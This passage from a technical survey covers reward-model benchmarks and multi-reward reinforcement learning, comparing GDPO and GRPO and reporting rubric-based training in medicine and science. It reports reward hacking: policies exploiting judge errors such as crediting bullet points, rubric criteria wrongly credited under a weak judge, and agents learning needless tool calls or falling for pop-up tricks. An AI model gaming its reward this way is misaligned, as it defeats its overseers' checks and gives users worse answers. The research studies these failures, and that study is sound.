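| Safety | 450 | One answer handled a harmful request properly and three did not |
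| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers replied to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers were right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow" |

In the first five areas, a reward model earns a point if it ranks the one good answer above the three bad ones. For the instruction-following items, all four answers come from the same model, so differences in general quality don't reveal the right one. In the ties area, every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training could push a policy to always give the same right answer, such as "red". The final score is the plain average of the six areas.

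Precise instruction following was the weakest area. The best overall model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. The median of the 21 listed models in this area was 45%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. RewardAgent's small programs are designed to catch errors of this kind. Average scores also hide differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than Skywork on mathematics but 18 points lower on focus.

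Those results date from mid-2025. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report 93.4% for GPT-5 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but on an easier version that leaves out the ties and splits each item into three pairs. A model must get all three pairs right to get the original item right. If its errors were independent, 93.4% on pairs would give about 81% on the original items. Errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make the true figure higher. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the four-way choice but uses 500 items to develop instructions for judges, so its results come from a smaller test set.

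### Judging single steps

Agent-RewardBench tests reward models for agents that take both images and text as input. Its seven scenarios are mobile apps, websites, desktop programs, driving, Minecraft, a virtual house and travel planning. In perception items, the reward model judges, for example, which of two answers correctly locates the "Sign In" button on a screen. In planning items, it compares two proposals for the next step or for an itinerary. Safety items include pop-ups meant to trick an agent into a harmful action, and dangerous requests in a household.

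Men et al. took tasks from existing datasets and collected responses from ten models. They paired correct responses with incorrect ones and used three small models to remove pairs that were too easy. Three graduate students then removed mislabelled pairs. These two steps cut the set from 1,443 pairs to 1,136. Each judge evaluates every pair twice, in opposite orders, and its score is the average. The overall result is the average over seven groups of items (two for perception, three for planning and two for safety), so planning counts more than perception or safety.

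| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4% | 69.6% | 37.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 71.2% | 22.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.5% | 51.8% | 38.7% | 49.7% |

Only one of the twelve judges tested, the small model Phi-3.5-vision, scored above 50% on safety, at 51.9%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50% when each pair is also judged in reverse order, so a much lower score means that the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the safe response on only 15% of the pop-up items, so using it as the reward would train an agent to fall for pop-ups. The scores show that good judgment in planning doesn't guarantee good judgment in safety, but all the judges date from 2024, so we can't tell from these results how current models would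 do.

### Judging whole rollouts

A step can look sensible in isolation and still be wrong because the user changed the request ten messages earlier. Plan-RewardBench therefore presents the judge with the available tools, the conversation and two complete rollouts, including every tool call and reply. The pairs belong to four families:

- In complex planning, the agent must carry out several connected subtasks, sometimes while the user changes the constraints.
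- In error recovery, a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent should find the cause and change its approach.
- In tool irrelevance, no available tool helps, so the agent should answer directly or admit what it can't do.
- In safety refusal, the agent should decline a harmful request before making any progress on it.

Seventy per cent of the rollouts are ordinary attempts by various agents. The rest contain deliberate faults. Programs inserted some of these, such as a dropped budget limit or a repeated failed call. A language model created the others by making small edits to the text of a good rollout, without changing its tool calls or their results. A panel of judges then scored each rollout from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring rollouts with lower-scoring ones. They kept a pair only if a direct comparison of the two gave the same order.

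The labels therefore come mostly from language models. Two people also judged 291 pairs and agreed with each other well, with kappas from 0.71 to 0.86. This shows people can make these judgments consistently, but the paper doesn't report how often the two judges agreed with the labels.

| Judge | Multi-turn planning, hard | Error recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
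| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70B preference model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 67.3% | 75.6% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 68.5% |

The average includes three other planning groups. The four judges have nearly equal overall scores but very different weaknesses. GPT-5 was the best of 21 models on safety but worse than chance on the hardest planning pairs. Both groups are small, at 51 and 73 pairs, so individual figures are uncertain. Length could also help a judge guess the answer on the safety pairs, since the rejected rollouts are nearly twice as long on average.

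Wang and colleagues report that judges often reward unnecessary tool calls, treat repeating a failed call as a recovery, and credit the agent for completing a plan that the user had since changed. In safety cases, some judges prefer an agent that says it lacks the tools over one that refuses on principle. A policy trained on such scores could learn to call tools it doesn't need, a habit that Zeng and colleagues also found after training on final answers alone. In that case, replacing an outcome reward with a judge would not fix the problem.

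Long inputs are another weakness. Judges that read two rollouts side by side fell below chance once the text exceeded about 32,000 tokens, while preference models, which score one rollout at a time, declined more gradually. But when Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by number of turns, the judges scored 65.8% on rollouts with more than 30 turns, and the preference models scored 52.0%. The amount of text seems to hurt side-by-side judges more than the number of turns does.

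Training models specifically to judge tool calls may help. *ToolRM* (2026) reports that small Qwen3 models trained this way became up to 17.94% more accurate and outperformed leading general models on the paper's own benchmark.

### Does a high score predict a better trained model?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how useful it will be for choosing among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. Men and colleagues used five judges to guide an agent's search on 100 web tasks and found a correlation of 0.981, though five judges are a very small sample. Wang and colleagues had judges choose the best of four attempts at tool-calling tasks. Random choice scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus 55.1 and a perfect selector 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about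 half of the possible gain.

The link is much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Tulu, lowest score with normal labels | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
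| Built on Tulu, best PPO result | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, more training data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted bad training results. Among reward models that shared the policy's origins and training prompts, a higher score brought no visible benefit above about 50. The reward model with the highest score was the best at choosing finished answers, but it was built on a different version of Llama and barely improved the policy. Without the three reward models with deliberately bad labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. This figure depends on which reward models the researchers chose to test, so it shouldn't be read as a general law. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of using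 the finished reward model.

Before RewardBench 2, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate with both selection and PPO results better than those of other benchmarks.

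Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasons. On the pairwise version of RewardBench 2, RRM-32B scored 88.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

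The two judges differed in how often they made correct choices for bad reasons. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a comforting reply to a cold one, but does so because the comforting reply has bullet points. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. They found that 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2 rested on bad reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that rewards bullet points can score well on a benchmark where good answers happen to have them, but during training the policy can add bullet points to everything. Judges that score answers against a rubric can be exploited in similar ways.

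Across the judges used for training, the policy's final performance had a correlation of 0.382 with ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.924 with accuracy that also required good reasons. Much of this difference comes from the collapse with RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the paper's figures give correlations of about 0.66 and 0.81. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but the evidence that ordinary accuracy is uninformative depends largely on that one case.

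The researchers also trained judges with a gated reward, which was 1 only if both the choice and the reasons were right. Policies trained with these judges scored higher on average than those trained with judges rewarded for the choice alone (59.7 against 57.6 with the 8B judges, and 61.7 against 59.4 with the 14B ones). But training with the gated 8B judge lowered the policy's score on a test of precise instruction following from 32.0 to 26.9. Its overall average still rose from 53.9 to 59.7, mostly because of better results in general conversation.

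RRM-32B also appears in Wang and colleagues' best-of-four test, where it raised the tool-calling score from 49.3 to 52.4. The judge that ruined a policy in training was therefore useful for picking among finished attempts. This is probably because four attempts give few chances to exploit a judge's mistakes, while a policy in training can produce thousands of answers and learns from those the judge overrates. The two agent benchmark papers validated their scores only by search and selection, and neither trained an agent on the scores of the judges it ranked. Their rankings are therefore a guide to picking a rollout, but their value for choosing a training reward is still unknown.

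## Why adding up rewards loses information in tool-calling training

When developers know the correct tool call in advance, they don't need a judge, because a program can compare the agent's call with the correct one and score the format, tool, parameter names and values separately. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) found that these detailed scores trained better agents than a single check of the whole call, but it added the scores together before GRPO turned them into advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding the scores first discards some of their information. The GDPO method, developed at NVIDIA, normalizes each reward before adding, and it improved the tool-calling agents by a few points. Later tests have given mixed results.

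### Scoring a tool call in pieces

ToolRL splits long conversations into single steps, each with a known correct call or calls. The format reward is 1 if the output contains the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. For correctness, a program awards points for three kinds of match:

- For tool names, it divides the number of tools that appear in both the agent's calls and the correct ones by the number that appear in either.
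- For parameter names, it computes the same ratio for each correct call.
- For parameter values, it gives one point for each value that matches.

If R_max is the agent's total and S_max the highest possible total, the correctness reward is

R_correct = 6 × R_max / S_max − 3

which runs from −3 to 3. The full reward adds the format score.

Suppose the correct call books a table and has three parameters: restaurant, day and number of people. The highest total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 points. A call with the wrong day gets 4 points and a correctness reward of 1.8. A call that leaves out the day gets 1 + 2/3 + 2 ≈ 3.67 points and a reward of 1.4.

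Qian and colleagues compared this reward with three coarser ones. One requires the tool names and parameter names to match exactly but still counts values one by one. Another gives credit for a call's parameters only if all of them are right. The coarsest gives credit only if everything matches. The table applies them to the booking example, assuming each version ranges from −3 to 3.

| Agent's call | Original | Exact names | All parameters | Whole call |
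|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong day | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | −3 |
| Day left out | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong tool, nothing matches | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

They trained three small models with each reward, using 4,000 examples and groups of four rollouts. The next table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling.

| Model | Untrained | Original | Exact names | All parameters | Whole call |
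|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41% | 46.20% | 40.71% | 37.65% | 36.72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04% | 52.98% | 52.06% | 51.36% | 51.40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09% | 44.10% | 39.82% | 38.62% | 35.95% |

Partial credit improved two of the models by more than 8 points and the third by less than 2. It probably helped by distinguishing near misses from useless calls when every rollout fails.

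The coarsest reward affected the models differently. On one of the benchmark's main groups of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B called tools almost as well with the coarsest reward as with the original (76.44% against 77.96%). But it recognised that no available tool was suitable in only 12.24% of cases, compared with 56.44% with the original reward. Before training, it had done so in 82.49% of cases, so even the original reward made it more likely to call a tool when it shouldn't. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score on the same tool-calling questions fell from 74.38% with the original reward to 52.00% with the coarsest, while its recognition of unsuitable tools hardly changed.

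Adding rewards didn't always help. With an added reward for longer reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23%, and it recognised unsuitable tools only 4.52% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B also got worse, while Llama-3.2-3B improved by 0.9 points. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 instead scores each call as a single pass or fail, while Tool-Zero uses separate scores and changes how strict they are during training.

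### What the total hides

Adding the scores into one reward loses information about how much each score contributed to the total. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which also removes information about how far apart the rollouts were.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with two rollouts scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout fails both checks and the other passes one, their totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.5, and divides by the sample standard deviation, 0.7071, which gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the better rollout passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and GRPO reinforces passing one check as strongly as passing two.

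Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), first computes an advantage for each reward k and each rollout j:

A_k,j = (r_k,j − mean(r_k,1, …, r_k,G)) / std(r_k,1, …, r_k,G)

It then adds them, with weights if the developer wants some rewards to count more:

A_j = w₁A_1,j + w₂A_2,j + …

For totals of (0, 1), only one reward differs between the rollouts, so the advantages are still ±0.7071. For (0, 2), both rewards differ, so the advantages add up to ±1.4142.

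Finally, GDPO normalizes these sums over every rollout for every question in the training batch:

Â_j = (A_j − mean_batch(A)) / (std_batch(A) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. The batch mean is already zero, because the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the step only rescales them. If a batch contained just the two groups above, ±0.7071 and ±1.4142 would become about ±0.55 and ±1.10, which keeps the two-to-one ratio. Without this step, some of the researchers' training runs failed to converge.

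### Rare successes and cancelled ones

With four rollouts, separate normalization can also break ties. Suppose only the first rollout passes check 1, the second and third pass check 2, and the fourth fails both.

| Rollout | r₁ | r₂ | Total | GRPO advantage | A₁ | A₂ | A₁ + A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
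| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the first three rollouts alike. Separate normalization favours the first because fewer rollouts passed its check. This makes sense if a rare success reflects a difficult skill, but a rare success can also be a grader's mistake. The effect grows with the size of the group. In a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of 3.75 on that reward, compared with 0.97 for each of eight successes. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason briefly, found that very rare successes made GRPO's updates too large and training unstable. It therefore divides by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's.

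GDPO still loses some information when it adds the advantages. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on reward 1 and (0, 0, 1) on reward 2. Every rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero. GDPO's advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for reward 1 and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for reward 2, which also add up to zero for every rollout when the rewards have equal weights. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but that is true only of each reward separately.

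The same happens whenever a group has two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards and every response has the same total. If the rewards vary, each response must pass one and fail the other, so their advantages cancel. GDPO can still help when there are more rewards or when the totals differ. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO gives the same update to different mixes of rewards with equal totals, while separate normalization usually does not.

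Normalizing each reward separately also removes differences in scale. ToolRL's correctness reward spans 6 points and its format reward spans 1, so correctness usually has much more influence on the total. Under GDPO with equal weights, both have the same influence in any group where both vary. A comparison of the two methods on ToolRL's rewards therefore measures the effect of changing the balance between format and correctness as well as the effect of keeping more information.

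*MO-GRPO* (2025), published four months before GDPO, proposed rescaling each reward according to its variance. It warned that without this rescaling, GRPO could improve one objective while making the others worse.

### Results in tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ToolRL's data and rewards, with five runs per method. The table gives averages on the Berkeley benchmark.

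| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.6 points and its rate of correctly formatted output by 4.3 points. The larger model gained 1.7 and 0.6 points. Neither model learned to handle multi-turn tasks, on which the best score was 4.59%.

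The third row shows the results of a simpler remedy, which is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then get different advantages, of ±0.5 and ±1. But the model's output had the correct format 0% of the time on average over the five runs, so it never learned the required format in any of them. One possible reason is that the division strengthens weak signals, such as a difference in format between equally correct calls. Without it, that difference is much smaller than the differences in correctness from other groups.

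The GRPO baseline in these tests is surprisingly weak. Qian and colleagues report 46.20% for the same 1.5B model trained with GRPO, which is 16 points above the GDPO paper's GRPO score and 13 above its GDPO score. The two papers report similar scores for the untrained model (19.41% and 17.88%), so the gap arises in training or in how each team tested the trained models. The GDPO paper doesn't explain it. Comparing the two methods is still useful because both used the same set-up, but GDPO's gain of 2.6 points might not carry over to a stronger baseline.

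### Models take the easier reward first

Keeping the rewards apart doesn't stop a model from favouring whichever is easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. The model then recovered more of its lost correctness with GDPO than with GRPO, and with GRPO its correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

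The final models were much more concise, but they were less accurate on the hardest test than before training. The table gives results on the AIME mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
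| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across these three models and five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four.

The obvious remedy is to give the length reward a smaller weight, which the researchers tested on the 7B model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

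With GRPO, this is partly because normalization can cancel the weight on an extra reward when every answer in a group is wrong, as with the retrieval bonus for search agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect in agents that received extra rewards for predictions. Varying the weight over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and all the runs collapsed.

GDPO applies its weights after normalizing each group, so they don't cancel in this way. But a smaller weight still leaves an incentive to be brief. If the chance of a correct answer is q within the length limit and p with a longer answer, the expected reward is q + w for a short answer and p for a long one, where w is the weight on the length reward. A longer answer therefore gets a higher expected reward only if p − q is greater than w, which is impossible at a weight of 1. At 0.5, the extra length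 must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Normalization alters the exact thresholds, but this may be why only the lowest weight had a clear effect.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues also tried a conditioned reward, the kind used in the restaurant example, where a click counted only if the facts were right:

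r_k counts if r_l ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold. In this experiment, the model earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

Under this rule, a short answer earns q(1 + w) on average, so its average bonus depends on its chance of being right. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem within the length limit and a 30% chance beyond it. At a weight of 1, the short answer earns an average of 1.1 under the original reward and the long one earns 0.3. Under the conditioned reward, the short answer earns 0.2 and the long one still earns 0.3. On an easy problem with chances of 90% and 95%, the short answer earns more even under the conditioned reward, at 1.8 compared with 0.95. The conditioned reward therefore encourages the model to write more only when the extra length raises its chance of success enough to outweigh the lost bonus.

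| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, original length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, original length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditioned reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one set of 30 problems, but it also led to more over-long answers. The resulting model was still more accurate and far more concise than the untrained one. The 4.6-point gain is about 22 of 480 answers, so its size is uncertain. On the other four sets of problems, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable. The share of over-long answers rose steadily as the researchers lowered the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25.

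Other developers have combined GDPO with conditions on the rewards. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn music files into readable programs, and replaces both rewards with a penalty if the program fails to run. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a search agent two bonuses of 0.1, one for sending several queries at once and one for including the correct answer in its notes. The agent gets them only if its final answer shares at least one word with the reference answer, which is a loose test of correctness. With GDPO's normalization, bonuses of 10 would give almost the same advantages as bonuses of 0.1, so only the separate weights can keep their effect small.

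### A third reward for code that runs

In a coding experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues first rewarded code for passing tests and, if it passed them all, for being short. They then added a reward for code that compiles and runs without errors, even if its output is wrong. The table shows the results of training DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO.

| Problem set | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Programs with errors, two rewards | Programs with errors, three rewards |
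|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% | 67.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% | 45.1% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Far fewer programs crashed, but the share of tests passed fell slightly on all four sets, so some failures had changed from crashes to wrong results. Under GRPO, however, adding the same reward raised the share of tests passed on three of the four sets. With all three rewards, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer crashes and fewer over-long answers.

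### Later tests of GDPO

Two papers have since compared GDPO with GRPO while proposing their own methods. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on tool calling, with five runs per method. It rewarded correct calls and longer reasoning, then added a reward for format. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing all tests and speed. The table shows tool-call accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs, and the share of coding problems solved on the first attempt.

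| Test | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, two rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% ± 3.2 | 50.9% ± 6.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2% ± 1.0 | 61.6% ± 2.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% ± 3.1 | 55.4% ± 2.0 |
| Tool calling, three rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.8% ± 8.0 | 55.3% ± 2.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4% ± 3.1 | 60.5% ± 3.1 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% ± 2.0 | 60.7% ± 2.0 |
| Coding, seven rewards | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
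| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO brought no clear gain with two rewards, helped two of the three models with three rewards, and helped only the largest model with seven. Its advantage therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of rewards, even though more rewards give it more distinctions to preserve.

*GD²PO* criticises GDPO for letting opposed advantages cancel when it adds them up. It leaves out rollouts whose rewards disagree. One version drops any rollout with both a positive and a negative advantage, and the other drops those in which too much of the signal cancels. In the four-rollout example above, both versions would discard the three rollouts that passed one check and keep only the one that failed both, so the model would learn what to avoid but would learn nothing from the partial successes.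 In the tests with three rewards, the better version for each model beat GDPO by 0.5 to 2.1 points, mostly within the variation between runs.

Hu and colleagues kept the summed reward and changed only what they divide it by. Their advantage is

A_j = Σ_k (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / (√(Σ_k Σ_m ρ_km) + ε)

where ρ_km is the correlation between rewards k and m within the group. This stops a reward with a large range from dominating the denominator. Rollouts with equal totals still get equal advantages, so the method doesn't recover the information about which reward earned the points. Yet it beat GDPO on average at all four model sizes, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. For these coding tasks, at least, the scale of the updates seems to have mattered more than breaking ties.

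Correlation between rewards may also limit the benefit of normalizing each one separately. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried four versions of a similar method on a search agent with five rewards. None beat a single reward that gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. According to Verma, an agent that searches well also tends to use its evidence better and to cost more, so the separate advantages partly cancel. These were small runs of Verma's own variant, and some crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about NVIDIA's version.

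Results from image generation are more favourable. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model to follow its prompts and to produce pictures people like. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse, while training on both with GDPO raised the prompt-following score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

A high score on some rewards can still make up for failing another, a problem that also affects rubrics. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that under GDPO a rollout that violates a safety rule can get a positive advantage if it does well enough otherwise. Suppose one rollout in a group of four is the only one to break the rule and the only one to succeed on two other rewards. With equal weights, the violation subtracts 1.5 from its advantage and the two successes add 3, so the total is positive and training would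 make the violation more likely. A gate on the whole reward, like those in the recommender method RecRM-RL, can prevent this if rollouts that fail the check always score below those that pass.

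## Rubric-trained models that score higher and answer worse

Researchers have studied rubric rewards most closely in models that write single answers, mostly to medical and scientific questions. In two 2026 studies of single-answer models, training raised the rubric score while other measures of quality fell. Better judges and better ways of combining the criteria reduced the damage but did not remove it. These models call no tools, so the results apply to agents only by analogy. But some developers already train agents on rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's whole rollout on helpfulness and on the safety of its tool use, tool arguments and replies.

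The usual reward is a weighted sum. A judge decides for each criterion k whether the answer meets it (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

In a training example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. A response earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said.

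### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with automatically generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Each run used one training judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92.1% of the time.

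Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject. For example, if the judge newly credits criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and all three models reject only the 10-point criterion, the rate is 10/20, or 50%. If even one of them accepts that criterion, the rate is zero.

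| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training against the weak judge improved the model at first. Its score on HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge ended at 31.6. Exploitation also rose by about 25 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the weak judge.

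Some or all of the steady 15–21% under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be ordinary disagreement between the judge and the panel rather than exploitation. The judge was about as accurate as the panel that checked it, scoring 80.2 on agreement with medical experts (macro-F1), while the three panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9. Disagreement is a poorer explanation for the rise under GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76.3, especially as the HealthBench score fell too. But part of that rise could come from real improvements running out, which would increase the share of errors in new credit even if the number of errors stayed the same.

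Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The criteria below are based on ones in their rubrics, but the answers are invented.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for at least three symptoms, and the answer lists two |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor first, and the answer only mentions that the treatment has risks |
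| Accepts a related claim or topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the statement that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, and the answer says that blood volume changes |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges. A developer who switches to a better judge can therefore expect fewer errors of the same kinds.

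The training judge's score did not show when answers began to get worse. Under the weak judge, it kept rising until the end or nearly the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. The researchers found a warning sign they could compute from the policy without running the panel. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. It tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

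### A rubric that mostly rewards adding things

Even the model trained with the strong judge got worse by another measure. A panel of models given the medical rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

| Rating without a rubric, 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
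| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings favoured short answers. Judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The factual correctness scale also counted errors per answer, and the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters against 2,086). Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (correlation −0.01). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more, but the extra false claims still make its answers worse for a patient, who has to pick them out.

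Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encourage this. Criteria that ask for something to be present carry 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The researchers did not test this explanation by rebalancing the rubrics, and they ran each set-up only once. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating given without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

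### How a missed decision gets paid for

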